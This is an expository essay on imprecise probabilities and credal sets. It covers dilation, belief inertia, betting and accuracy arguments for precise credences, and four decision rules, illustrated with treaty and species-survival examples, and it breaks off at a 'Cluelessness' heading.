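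An observation dilates an event if every possible result lowers the event's lower probability and raises its upper probability. Pedersen and Wheeler give an example in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*. They combine a fair coin with an independent event whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, and ask whether the two "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and the event happens, or the coin lands tails and the event doesn't happen. Before anyone sees the coin, the probability of a match is exactly one half. Afterwards, it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

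The credal set can be pictured as a committee whose members all agree on 0.5 before the report. One member thinks the sensor is right 90% of the time and believes the report. Another thinks it is wrong 90% of the time and believes the opposite. The report makes them disagree about the treaty because they already disagreed about the sensor. The other possible report would have swapped their positions but left the range the same. This is one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that lower and upper probabilities leave out part of what a person believes.

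The report is useless here only because the forecaster doesn't know whether it is evidence for or against the treaty being in force. If the accuracy were between 0.7 and 0.9, a report that the treaty is in force would give a range of 0.7 to 0.9. That is wider than a single number, but the forecaster would have learned something. A report from a sensor known to be right exactly half the time is irrelevant under every distribution, so the probability stays at 0.5.

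Dilation also differs from the gradual spreading in earlier sections in that it happens at once, with no change in the system. It occurs because the forecaster cannot say precisely how the evidence relates to the state. In a system that mixes, the extra width shrinks over time. If the treaty's range has dilated to a width of 0.8, the width is 0.604 a year later and 0.32 after five years. Without the sensor it would have been 0.24 by then, so most of the extra width is gone.

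### What makes dilation possible

I. J. Good's published reply to critics in 1974 seems to be the first printed record of dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in 1993, and their results show that it depends on how the event and the observation are related. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, set out the main theorems:

- If an observation dilates an event, every distribution that gives the event its lowest probability after some result must treat that result as evidence against the event. Every distribution that gives the highest probability must treat it as evidence in favour.
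- If the credal set is closed and convex, it must also contain, for each result, a distribution under which the event and the result are independent.
- Dilation is certain if, for each result, some distribution with the lowest initial probability treats the result as evidence against the event, and some distribution with the highest initial probability treats it as evidence in favour.

An observation cannot widen the range of probabilities for an event if the two are independent under every distribution in the set. In the sensor example, the report lowers the probability of what it states under the distributions with an accuracy below one half, raises it under those above one half, and leaves it unchanged under the one at exactly one half.

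The third theorem also shows that a little doubt about a sensor's accuracy is enough to widen the range. Suppose the forecaster starts with the ten-year range for the treaty, 0.371 to 0.639, and knows only that the sensor's accuracy is between 0.45 and 0.55. The accuracy is close to chance and known to within 0.05, yet the range widens to between 0.326 and 0.684 whatever the sensor reports. With an accuracy between 0.1 and 0.9, it would widen to between 0.06 and 0.94.

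These theorems give necessary conditions for dilation and a sufficient condition, but none that is both. Pedersen and Wheeler provide one by considering distributions near the extremes as well as at them. An observation dilates an event exactly when, for each result, the result is evidence against the event under every distribution that comes close enough to the lowest updated probability, and evidence in favour under every distribution that comes close enough to the highest. For the sensor, "close enough" means within 0.4, the distance from either end of the range to one half.

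Dilation can occur even when beliefs about each event separately are precise. In an example originally from Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but may arrange the second toss so that its outcome depends on the first in some unknown way. The probability of heads is exactly one half on each toss, but the probability of two heads could be anything from 0 to one half. Once an observer sees the second toss, the probability that the first landed heads therefore ranges from 0 to 1.

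### Does more data cure it?

Statisticians have reason to hope that observations always narrow the range. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people agree about which events are possible and keep learning from the same evidence, each should be certain that their opinions will eventually converge. In 1990, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended this result to closed convex sets of probability distributions with finitely many corners, provided that all the distributions in a set agree about which events are possible.

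But opinions may take a long time to converge, and some questions become harder as the data grow. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1994) examine such a case in *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities*, building on work by Pericchi and Walley. A 95% confidence interval is calculated from data by a method that gives it a 0.95 probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. Before the data are collected, every distribution in a credal set therefore gives a probability of exactly 0.95 that the interval will contain the true value. If the credal set for the true value is a contamination model, some of its distributions will have their free weight just outside the interval once the data are known.

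The effect grows with the sample size. Suppose the best model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ε is 0.1, and each observation has a standard deviation of 1. Even if the sample mean is exactly 0, the value most likely under the best model, the lower probability that the interval contains the true value falls from 0.82 after 100 observations to 0.36 after 10,000 and 0.055 after a million, while the upper probability approaches 1.

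The interval shrinks as observations accumulate, so the claim becomes more exact, which makes this result less alarming than it sounds. For the fixed claim that the true value is within 0.5 of the sample mean, the lower probability is above 0.999 after 100 observations. Herron and colleagues also find that the dilation disappears in the long run if the intervals shrink slightly more slowly, in proportion to √(log n / n) instead of 1/√n. A forecaster can therefore learn about the value from more data but still be unable to vouch for the most precise claim that the data would ordinarily support.

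Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, dispute the common view that dilation is the opposite of opinions converging. Dilation concerns one chosen event, whereas Blackwell and Dubins measured disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for any one event. In Pedersen and Wheeler's coin example, the greatest disagreement in the set is 0.8 both before and after anyone sees the coin. In the sensor example, the committee members also start out disagreeing by 0.8, about whether the sensor will be right. The sensor's report shifts that disagreement to the question the forecaster cares about without making it larger.

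Sometimes the total does grow, and Stewart and Nielsen call this distention. An observation distends a credal set if every possible result increases the largest total variation distance between its members. They give an example with four outcomes and two distributions:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second distribution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

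The two distributions differ by at most 0.1 on any event. Learning that the outcome is 1 or 2 raises this maximum difference to 0.167, and learning that it is 3 or 4 raises it to 0.107. No observation dilates any event in this example, so distention can occur without dilation, and the reverse is also possible. If the distributions belong to two people who must nearly agree before they can act, an experimenter could deliberately choose an experiment that is certain to increase their disagreement. For a forecaster with a single question, dilation is the more relevant danger.

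### Paying not to learn

In 1967, Good proved that someone who has a single probability distribution and maximizes expected utility never loses, on average, by looking at free information before deciding. Frank Ramsey had the same idea decades earlier. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that dilation conflicts with this result.

Pedersen and Wheeler show why a forecaster might pay to avoid an observation, using a choice that also fits the sensor. A bet wins a dollar if the treaty is in force and loses a dollar if it has lapsed. The only alternative is a certain loss of 50 cents. Before the sensor reports, the bet has an expected value of zero, so the forecaster takes it. After either report, the probability that the treaty is in force could be as low as 0.1, which would give the bet an expected value of −80 cents. A forecaster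 who follows the maximin rule then accepts the certain loss. Because they can foresee this, they would pay up to 50 cents not to see the report. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld call such a payment "negative tuition".

This result depends at least as much on the decision rule as on the use of sets of probabilities, though critics cite it as a reason to reject the sets. Another rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. After the report, it allows both the bet, which is best if the probability that the treaty is in force is above 0.25, and the certain loss, which is best if that probability is below 0.25. Pedersen and Wheeler note that E-admissibility permits people to refuse free information but never requires them to. People never refuse it if they choose among the admissible options by using the least informative of the distributions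 that support those options. Seidenfeld himself responds to the problem by rejecting maximin and keeping dilation.

The loss also occurs only because the forecaster cannot commit to a plan in advance. Taking the bet whatever the sensor reports has an expected value of zero under every distribution, so a forecaster who could commit to doing so would be no worse off for seeing the report. The loss reflects the same failure of dynamic consistency as the treaty ticket example. A rectangular credal set avoids this failure, but only because the range is already 0.1 to 0.9 before the sensor reports.

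Pedersen and Wheeler go further and deny that Good's result is a general principle of rationality, since it assumes much about a person's future preferences, beliefs and choices. They add that single probabilities can violate it too. Some theories of probability allow an event to have a probability of one half now, even though each of infinitely many possible results of an experiment would raise it to 1. Anyone running that experiment would know in advance that their probability would rise. Most statisticians exclude such cases with an extra axiom, countable additivity, so the comparison does not excuse dilation, but it does show that people usually respond to objections of this kind by trying to repair a theory before they give it up.

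### White's painted coin

The best-known objection to dilation doesn't involve a decision. In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), the philosopher Roger White imagines someone who has no idea whether a certain claim is true. A friend who knows writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The friend then paints over the coin's own markings and tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up.

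The coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the two should now have the same probability. Before the toss, heads had a probability of one half, while the claim's probability ranged from 0 to 1. If the claim moves to one half, the person has learned about an unrelated matter from the toss of a fair coin. If heads moves to a range of 0 to 1, the person has lost a well-founded belief by looking at a painted face that seems to give no evidence of how the coin landed. The same would have happened if the denial had come up. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that the person should have given the claim a probability of one half from the start.

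In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that the puzzle exposes an inconsistency. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires people's present beliefs to agree with the beliefs they expect to hold later. The person in White's story knows that they will soon have a range of 0 to 1 for heads, so the principle requires them to have that range already, even though they know the coin is fair. Topey concludes that defenders of sets of probabilities must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in this case.

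There is a case for rejecting Reflection, at least when it is applied to ranges. Each member of the committee obeys it. A member who is 90% sure of the claim will give heads a probability of 0.9 if the claim shows and 0.1 if the denial shows, which averages to one half. The person can predict the range, but it is the same in both cases only because it leaves out which member holds which view.

James M. Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of probabilities, accepts that the range for heads should widen. He argues that an observation can be uninformative either because it is independent of the event or because it interacts with the event in an unknown way, and that White's story is the second kind. In a passage quoted by Pedersen and Wheeler, Joyce says of a similar coin game that there is "no justification for treating the events as independent". If someone were sure the claim was true, seeing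 it would prove to them that the coin had landed heads. Someone who doesn't know whether the claim is true therefore has evidence about the coin but cannot interpret it.

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each partly right. They analyse a version in which one coin is fair, another has an unknown bias, and an announcer says whether the two tosses matched. If the biased coin lands heads with probability β, the fair coin's probability of heads after the announcement of a match is also β. Joyce is therefore right that the announcement and the fair toss are not independent. But with sets of probabilities, an observation can leave an event's range unchanged, and so be irrelevant to it, without being independent of it under every distribution. Irrelevance can also hold in only one direction. They construct a model in which the announcement leaves the fair coin's probability of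 heads at one half, as White would like, but seeing the fair coin widens the range of probabilities for a match.

They therefore distinguish proper dilation, where the model correctly represents what a person knows about how the events are related, from improper dilation, where it does not. To support keeping one half, they describe a repeated bet. After each match, a player guesses how the fair coin landed, winning a euro if right and losing one if wrong. A player who always guesses heads loses an average of 20 cents per toss if β is 0.3, but one who chooses each guess by flipping another fair coin breaks even whatever β is.

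The betting argument is weak, however, because random guessing breaks even in any game with equal stakes. Pedersen and Wheeler admit that it would also break even on Walley's two tosses, where they think dilation is reasonable. Random guessing is a safe way to act, but that doesn't settle what people should believe. Their model also needs a separate judgement to set the updated probability at one half, since updating each distribution by Bayes' rule gives β. Anyone who keeps that rule and doesn't know β has to accept Joyce's answer. It is counterintuitive, but it correctly reflects that the value of the evidence depends on something the person doesn't know.

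### Beliefs that evidence cannot move

Under dilation, evidence widens the range. In belief inertia, the range starts so wide that no finite amount of evidence can narrow it.

Suppose an urn contains either only green balls or half green and half red ones. Each green ball drawn and put back doubles the odds of "only green", so twenty in a row multiply them by about a million. A starting probability of one half rises to about 0.999999. But if the starting probability could be anything from 0 to 1, it could be one in a billion, which rises only to about one in a thousand, and lower starting points end lower still. So the range is still 0 to 1 after twenty green draws, and would be after a thousand.

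Setting a lower limit above zero on the initial probability removes the problem. If "only green" starts with a probability of at least 0.01, its lower probability rises to 0.91 after ten green balls and to 0.9999 after twenty. The exact limit has little lasting effect, because each tenfold reduction requires only three or four more green draws to offset.

Walley knew that total ignorance about such hypotheses prevents learning. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013), Susanna Rinard uses this to argue against the view that a person without evidence should have a range of 0 to 1. Joyce discusses a coin of unknown bias, where the credal set contains every possible opinion about the bias. Some of these opinions favor tails as strongly as if the coin had already landed tails a million times, so even after a thousand heads in a row they give tails a high probability on the next toss. Joyce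 accepts that nothing can be learned in such a case.

Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this problem affects almost all of a person's beliefs, not only those about coins. Joyce's reason for using sets is that people should not believe more than their evidence supports, so the set should include every distribution compatible with the evidence. But a person who has no evidence yet can exclude almost nothing, so their starting set must include distributions that barely respond to evidence about nearly everything. Updating changes the members of the set without removing these distributions. Vallinder concludes that the choice of a starting set must be largely subjective. That is a real concession, because sets were meant to avoid the arbitrary choice of starting point that single probabilities require.

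The available remedies all involve some choice of this kind. Walley chose to limit how slowly the distributions may respond to evidence. In his model for a coin, an initial opinion counts for as much as s flips' worth of evidence. After k heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any flips, 0.583 to 0.75 after seven heads in ten, and 0.686 to 0.706 after seventy in a hundred. The forecaster starts with no view about the next flip and learns quickly, but is less ignorant than they appear. With s = 2, the model gives a probability of at most one third that the first two flips differ, while for a fair coin that probability is one half.

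Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, suggests that rules of rationality may apply to the set as a whole, not only to each distribution in it. A set could then be unreasonable even if each of its members would be acceptable alone. This gives defenders of sets more grounds to exclude those that observations cannot narrow, though they still have to say which sets to exclude. Moss also uses the idea to answer the objection from Reflection.

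Another approach is to drop distributions that predicted the evidence badly. In *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007), Epstein and Schneider keep a distribution only if it made the data at least a fixed fraction as probable as the best-fitting distribution did. If that fraction is one tenth, drawing ten green balls eliminates every distribution that initially gave "only green" a probability below about 0.099. The range for "only green," initially 0 to 1, is now 0.99 to 1. Learning is therefore possible even from a completely uninformative range, but the method requires a threshold that the evidence does not supply, and it departs from updating each distribution separately.

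### Ambiguity that never goes away

In Epstein and Schneider's model, as with Chen and Epstein's urns, even a forecaster who learns as fast as possible may be left with some doubt, however long the record. Suppose someone draws a ball every day from a new urn of ten balls. Eight of the balls have the same mix of colours in every urn, while an unknown procedure chooses the other two afresh each time. A long enough record might show that five of the eight are black. But tomorrow's other two could both be black or both be some other colour, so the probability of drawing a black ball could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

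Estimating the treaty's yearly probability of staying in force takes far longer than finding out whether it is in force. If that probability is fixed somewhere between 0.765 and 0.865, estimating it with a 95% confidence interval half as wide as that range takes roughly 900 observed years in force. Nobody can wait that long for one treaty, but records of 900 similar treaties for a year each would work as well if they all had the same probability. If the probability can change freely within its range every year, even those records don't narrow next year's range. The forecaster then has to keep checking every two years whether the treaty is in force, because no amount of past data can lengthen the time between checks.

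## Why not use a single distribution over the unknown dynamics?

When the law that governs a system is unknown, a Bayesian who prefers single probabilities can give each possible law a prior probability and average the forecasts. This produces one number for each date instead of a growing range.

The species' hazard is between 0.005 and 0.05 per step. Suppose for simplicity that it is one of these two values and never changes. The species survives 50 steps with probability 0.78 under the lower hazard and 0.08 under the higher one. If the two hazards are equally likely, the forecast probability of survival is 0.43.

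The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast depends heavily on the odds assigned to the hazards. If w is the weight on the lower hazard, the forecast is 0.08 + 0.70w, where 0.70 is the width of the original range. This gives about 0.15 for w = 0.1 and 0.71 for w = 0.9. Averaging has moved the uncertainty about the hazard into the choice of w, and without observations there are no data to correct that choice.

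The prior would matter little if we had data on enough similar cases. Suppose a hundred other species share the same unknown hazard, and all of them survive one step. This multiplies the odds on the lower hazard by about 102. Forecasters who began with w = 0.1 and w = 0.9 would then give probabilities of 0.72 and 0.78 for survival over 50 steps.

### What else the prior has to settle

Without such data, treating all possibilities as equally probable does not give a single neutral prior, because the forecast depends on how the possibilities are described. The forecast for 50 steps is 0.31 if all hazards between 0.005 and 0.05 are equally probable, but 0.57 if all expected lifetimes between 20 and 200 steps are equally probable. A constant hazard and the expected lifetime it implies describe the same fact, since each is 1 divided by the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a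 similar pair from climate science, how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls.

The prior also has to cover how the hazard changes over time. With even odds on the two hazards, the probability of surviving 50 steps is 0.43 if the hazard is fixed, 0.34 if it is redrawn once, halfway through, and 0.25 if it is redrawn at every step. A forecaster who first averages the two hazards to 0.0275 and then compounds that average gets 0.25, which is too low if the hazard is fixed.

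| Steps | Survival forecast, fixed hazard | Survival if 0.0275 compounds | Weight on the lower hazard, given survival | Average hazard at the next step, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0275 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.0224 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.0054 |

The average hazard falls although the species never becomes safer. A species with the higher hazard has probably died out by step 50, so one that is still alive probably has the lower hazard. The forecaster can work this out without observing anything. At long horizons the forecast is close to w times the survival probability under the lower hazard, so it depends on the most favourable law and the weight the forecaster gives it.

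### Is it only a limit of human reasoning?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, and others think that ordinary Bayesian methods can handle such doubts. On this view, "Knightian uncertainty" is a label for several limitations of reasoners with finite time and memory. They may not think of the right hypothesis, or may not know their own confidence to more than a digit or two. But they can give some probability to "something I haven't thought of", expect to change their minds, and value new information accordingly. When they have to act, they must use some estimate, however rough. DiGiovanni responds to this view in *Should you go with your best guess?*

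Much of this is good advice, and people who use credal sets can follow it too. But it still requires a number that the evidence may not determine. Suppose the species forecaster sets aside a probability of 0.2 for laws nobody has thought of. The known laws contribute 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.34 to the survival forecast, and the rest depends on the probability of survival under the unknown laws. If the forecaster doesn't specify that probability, the forecast is anywhere from 0.34 to 0.54, the range given by a contamination model with ε = 0.2.

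DiGiovanni also denies that indeterminate beliefs are precise beliefs not yet worked out. One difference is how they respond to small changes in evidence. In his example, someone cannot say whether a campaign to pause AI development would raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed a letter supporting a pause. If the number rises to 40,000, a person who had thought the two effects exactly equally probable should now lean towards the pause, but a person with no view either way can take the new signatures into account and still have none.

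### The argument from bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Its argument uses two bets, which can be restated for the species. Bet A loses $10 if the species survives 50 steps and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, swaps these payoffs. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5.

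A forecaster with a single probability of survival always takes at least one of the bets, because A is favourable if that probability is below 0.6 and B is favourable if it is above 0.4. But for a forecaster whose probability of survival ranges from 0.08 to 0.78, the expected value of A runs from −$4.50 to $13.10, and that of B from −$8.10 to $9.50. Many decision rules for credal sets allow this forecaster to refuse each bet, and so to give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

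Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The forecaster could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if the species survives would be worth exactly $43 to them, but it is hard to see how evidence too vague for an exact probability could justify an exact price. Or a rule could require the forecaster to accept B after refusing A. But someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from B whether or not anyone offered them A first.

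Maximin avoids the problem, as Carr (2019) notes in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. A maximin forecaster who looks ahead knows that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If they accept A, they will accept B to remove the risk of a loss, and end up with $5. So they accept both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of rule for credal sets does forbid refusing both bets. But maximin can lead people to pay to avoid information, as described earlier.

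Other replies do not change the decision rule. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think a rule may permit people to refuse both bets, provided it does not require them to. Roberts (2013) argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise beliefs are a case of vagueness. The bets show that someone with a range has to consider a series of choices together, but they give the species forecaster no reason to choose one value of w over another, since every value avoids the loss.

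### The argument from accuracy

A different argument for precision starts from the idea that beliefs should be as close to the truth as possible. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) considers a coin whose chance of landing heads is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.95. She argues that accuracy cannot be the reason to hold a range of probabilities for heads, which defenders of credal sets say the evidence requires.

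Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures how accurate a belief turns out to be, and the range scores 0.6 if the coin lands heads. As a precise probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, its score for heads rises from 0 to 1 without jumps, so some precise probability also scores 0.6. If the two beliefs scored differently for tails, one would be better for tails and equally good for heads. Schoenfield assumes that a reasonable score never lets one coherent belief beat another in this way, so the two must also score the same for tails. The range is therefore no more accurate than that precise probability, however the coin lands. She argues that using scores that are not single numbers would not justify the requirement either.

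This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that all rules about belief exist to promote accuracy. Joyce holds that view and also defends credal sets, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Scoring imprecise credences* that the two positions are incompatible. They rely on a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they believe. Work on the problem continues. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), for example, extends scoring rules to credal sets.

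The theorem also makes it harder to keep a record of who gives good ranges. But Schoenfield's argument shows only that some precise probability is as accurate as the range. Which probability depends on the score, so the argument doesn't help in choosing w.

Perhaps the forecaster can simply pick a number. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield defend a similar view in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They argue that it can be rational to go from an imprecise belief to a precise one without new evidence, but never the reverse. If they are right, someone with the range 0.08 to 0.78 may settle on 0.43, although nothing in the evidence singles it out.

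### Which choice is arbitrary?

The main argument against a single prior is that choosing one goes beyond the evidence. DiGiovanni thinks that when considerations conflict and we have no basis for weighing them, we should suspend judgement about the weights. In *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, he says that his case relies heavily on the premise that we should not narrow our beliefs arbitrarily. Someone who rejects this premise, as Builes and colleagues in effect do, has much less reason to avoid a precise prior.

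Joyce gives an example of how much a prior can commit us to. Suppose a coin might have any bias, and we treat every bias as equally probable. The probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is then 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that knowing nothing about the coin could justify preferring a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one. Carr replies that a person can have this precise probability and also be unsure whether it is the rational one.

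She also argues that the charge of arbitrariness applies to ranges of probabilities. In an example from Elga, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If the evidence doesn't justify any single probability that the next item is toothpaste, why would it justify a range of exactly 0.2 to 0.8, and not 0.2 to 0.80001? If both ranges are acceptable, several precise probabilities might be acceptable too. Using the whole interval from 0 to 1 avoids the choice, but it would make almost all of our beliefs vacuous, because we rarely know objective chances.

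Defenders of ranges usually answer that beliefs are vague and that the exact endpoints are a simplification. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, compares the endpoints to the boundary of "tall". No exact height separates people who are clearly tall from those who clearly are not, and adding a category of borderline cases only creates new boundaries that are just as sharp. She suggests treating a set of probabilities as a partial description of someone's beliefs. For example, it can be true that someone's probability of finding a four-leaf clover tomorrow is below 0.1, and also that it is below 0.01, without either number being the exact edge of their belief. *Vagueness and imprecise credence* (2019) instead treats the word "credence" as vague.

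Carr thinks that if some probabilities fit the evidence better than others, we can give them more weight and take the weighted average, which is a single probability. In her view, the weights express how confident a person is that each probability is the rational one. DiGiovanni replies that we often have no better grounds for these weights than for the original probabilities. A person forced to name a number might say 0.45, but this does not show that they already believed it. Carr herself says that her view should not specify which precise probability is rational when the evidence is unclear, so it gives the species forecaster no value for w.

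The endpoints matter less than w in the species example, at least over moderate horizons. Changing the lowest hazard from 0.005 to 0.004 raises the upper bound on survival over 50 steps from 0.78 to 0.82, and changing the highest from 0.05 to 0.06 reduces the lower bound from 0.08 to 0.05. But vague endpoints don't justify leaving open whether the range includes zero, because a possible hazard of zero eventually leads to total ignorance.

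### What forecasting records show

Some people forecast political events with precise probabilities and do clearly better than chance. Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, takes this as a reason to trust similar guesses about which actions do more good. If good forecasters had replaced their numbers with wide ranges, they would probably have lost useful information.

DiGiovanni broadly accepts this but thinks it settles little about unfamiliar subjects. To apply the record to the distant future, we need to judge how well forecasting skill carries over, and we have no direct evidence of that. A record may also justify two decimal places but not a third, which can matter when an event is rare. And a decision usually depends on many quantities, so moderate imprecision in each can make the result very imprecise.

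This seems right for long forecasts without observations. Even a good record of one-step forecasts may provide little information about w, because the two hazards give next-step survival probabilities of 0.995 and 0.95, which take many cases to tell apart. The record is evidence against wide ranges, however, in fields where forecasters have been tested on similar questions over similar periods.

### When does the disagreement change a decision?

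Two forecasters may use the same model and still report very different probabilities. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, says this often happens in discussions of AI risk. Some people report the probability their model implies, while others first adjust it for flaws in the model that they cannot identify. If someone in the first group gives a 90% probability of catastrophe, someone in the second may take this as a claim to predict the future with impossible confidence. The two then argue about that claim instead of the model.

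He recommends saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", a claim listeners can discuss regardless of what adjustment they would make. Speakers who give a number can say what it leaves out. The species forecaster who set aside 0.2 for unknown laws could report 34% for survival, 46% for extinction and 20% unassigned. Ngo's adjustments are themselves estimates, so people can report this way whether or not they believe in single probabilities.

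Ngo thinks the disagreement often makes little difference to what people should do, because the best plan is usually the one their models support. The main exception he gives is that someone who expects large gaps in every model would spend more on preparing for surprises.

The species example shows when he is right. Suppose a measure would halve the hazard. For every hazard in the range, this raises the probability of surviving 50 steps by at least 0.10. Forecasters with any value of w, or with none, should therefore adopt the measure if a 0.10 increase in that probability is worth more than the measure costs.

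Suppose a project costs $30 and pays $100 only if the species is still alive after 50 steps. A forecaster with a single prior should pay for it if w is above 0.32 and decline if w is below that. For a forecaster with the full range, the expected profit ranges from −$22 to $48. Both would pay for the project if it cost $5, and neither would if it cost $80. Their decisions can differ only at prices between about $8 and $78, where the forecaster with a range needs a further rule to choose.

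## How can one choose between plans when long-run ranges are wide?

Over long horizons, the ranges of expected values that a credal set gives to different plans often overlap. People commonly use one of four rules to choose between such plans, and the rules can lead to different choices even in a small problem.

### Four rules applied to one choice

Suppose a conservation trust can afford one of four projects, none of which affects whether a species survives the next 50 steps. A research station will be worth 100 if the species survives to be studied and nothing if it dies out. A gene bank will be worth nothing if the species survives and 100 if it dies out. A footpath will be worth 30 either way. A viewing platform will be worth 35 if the species survives and 10 if it dies out. As before, the probability of survival is between 0.08 and 0.78.

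| Project | Value if the species survives | Value if it dies out | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research station | 100 | 0 | 8 to 78 | 84 |
| Gene bank | 0 | 100 | 22 to 92 | 56 |
| Footpath | 30 | 30 | 30 | 62 |
| Viewing platform | 35 | 10 | 12 to 29.5 | 80 |

An option's regret under a given distribution is the gap between its expected value and that of the best available option. The last column gives the largest regret under any distribution in the set.

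Maximin picks the footpath because its lowest expected value is higher than that of any of the other three options. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that this rule forces people to act as if the worst estimate for every option were correct. The worst estimates for the station and the gene bank cannot both be correct, because one assumes a survival probability of 0.08 and the other 0.78.

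Under maximality, one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set, and people may choose any option that no other option beats. The footpath beats the platform, which is worth more than 30 only if the survival probability is above 0.8. This is the only case in which one project beats another, so people may choose the station, the gene bank or the footpath.

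E-admissibility allows only options that are best under at least one distribution. The station is best if the survival probability is above one half, and the gene bank is best if it is below. The footpath is never best, because the better of the other two is always worth at least 50. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the gene bank.

Oddly, E-admissibility does not reduce to comparisons between pairs of options. It allows the footpath when either the station or the gene bank is the only alternative, but forbids it when both are available. Mogensen counts this against the rule, and also objects that it rules out the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn. He doesn't claim that maximality is correct, but he knows of no rival that is better overall.

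Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice between existing plans, even if nobody takes the new option. Suppose the trust could also build a larger station, worth 120 if the species survives. The gene bank's largest regret would rise to 72 and the footpath's only to 64, so the choice would switch from the gene bank to the footpath.

### Comparing plans directly

Wide ranges do not always make a choice difficult, as the measure to halve the hazard showed, because the choice depends on the difference between the plans. Suppose a weaker policy would cut the species' hazard by a tenth, whatever that hazard is. The probability of surviving 50 steps is between 0.08 and 0.78 without the policy, and between 0.10 and 0.80 with it. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the policy is better for every possible hazard.

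| Hazard without the policy | Survival without the policy | Survival with the policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.364 | 0.403 | 0.039 |
| 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.023 |

The policy always raises the probability of survival by between 0.020 and 0.039. If survival is worth 100, a planner who follows maximality must adopt the policy if it costs less than 2.0 and reject it if it costs more than 3.9. Either choice is allowed only in the narrow range between these costs, even though the forecaster hardly knows whether the species will survive.

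Subtracting one range from the other would give a change in survival probability of anywhere from −0.68 to 0.72. These extremes pair the highest hazard under one plan with the lowest under the other, even though both plans face the same hazard. This is the same mistake as carrying the probabilities of a and b forward separately in the treaty calculation. One can avoid it by calculating the difference for each hazard and then finding the smallest and largest differences.

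The policy is still better even if the hazard changes at every step, provided the changes would be the same with and without the policy.

### When the comparison breaks down

The comparison fails if the unknown hazard may differ between the options. Suppose the trust must choose one of two islands for the species and can carry out the policy on only one of them. Each island has a hazard between 0.005 and 0.05 before any policy, and the trust doesn't know how the two hazards are related. The difference in survival probability now does range from −0.68 to 0.72. The trust can be sure that the island with the policy is better only if it knows that that island's hazard before the policy is less than 1.11 times the other's. It can know this without knowing either hazard.

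In the treaty example, the comparison between plans depends on whether today's choice can affect the later probabilities of change. If a government can keep the treaty or let it lapse, and the same unknown yearly probabilities apply either way, keeping it raises the probability that a treaty is in force 20 years later by less than 0.002. If the yearly probabilities may depend on today's choice, the effect could be anything from about −0.27 to 0.27, and this range stays at least that wide however long the horizon. A set that allows the probabilities to depend on history also allows them to depend on today's choice, because that choice becomes part of the history. A planner who calculates bounds for each plan separately may therefore be unable to rank plans that the original beliefs could rank.

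The policy might also backfire. If it could change the hazard by anything between a 10% cut and a 5% increase, its effect on survival would range from −0.018 to 0.039. Maximality would allow the trust to adopt it or not, though the possible harm would still be small. If the policy instead had some probability of raising the hazard by half, and otherwise cut it by a tenth, adopting it would be better for every hazard in the range only if that probability were below about 0.18. For many plans with distant effects, nobody can give such a limit on the probability of backfiring.

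### Cluelessness

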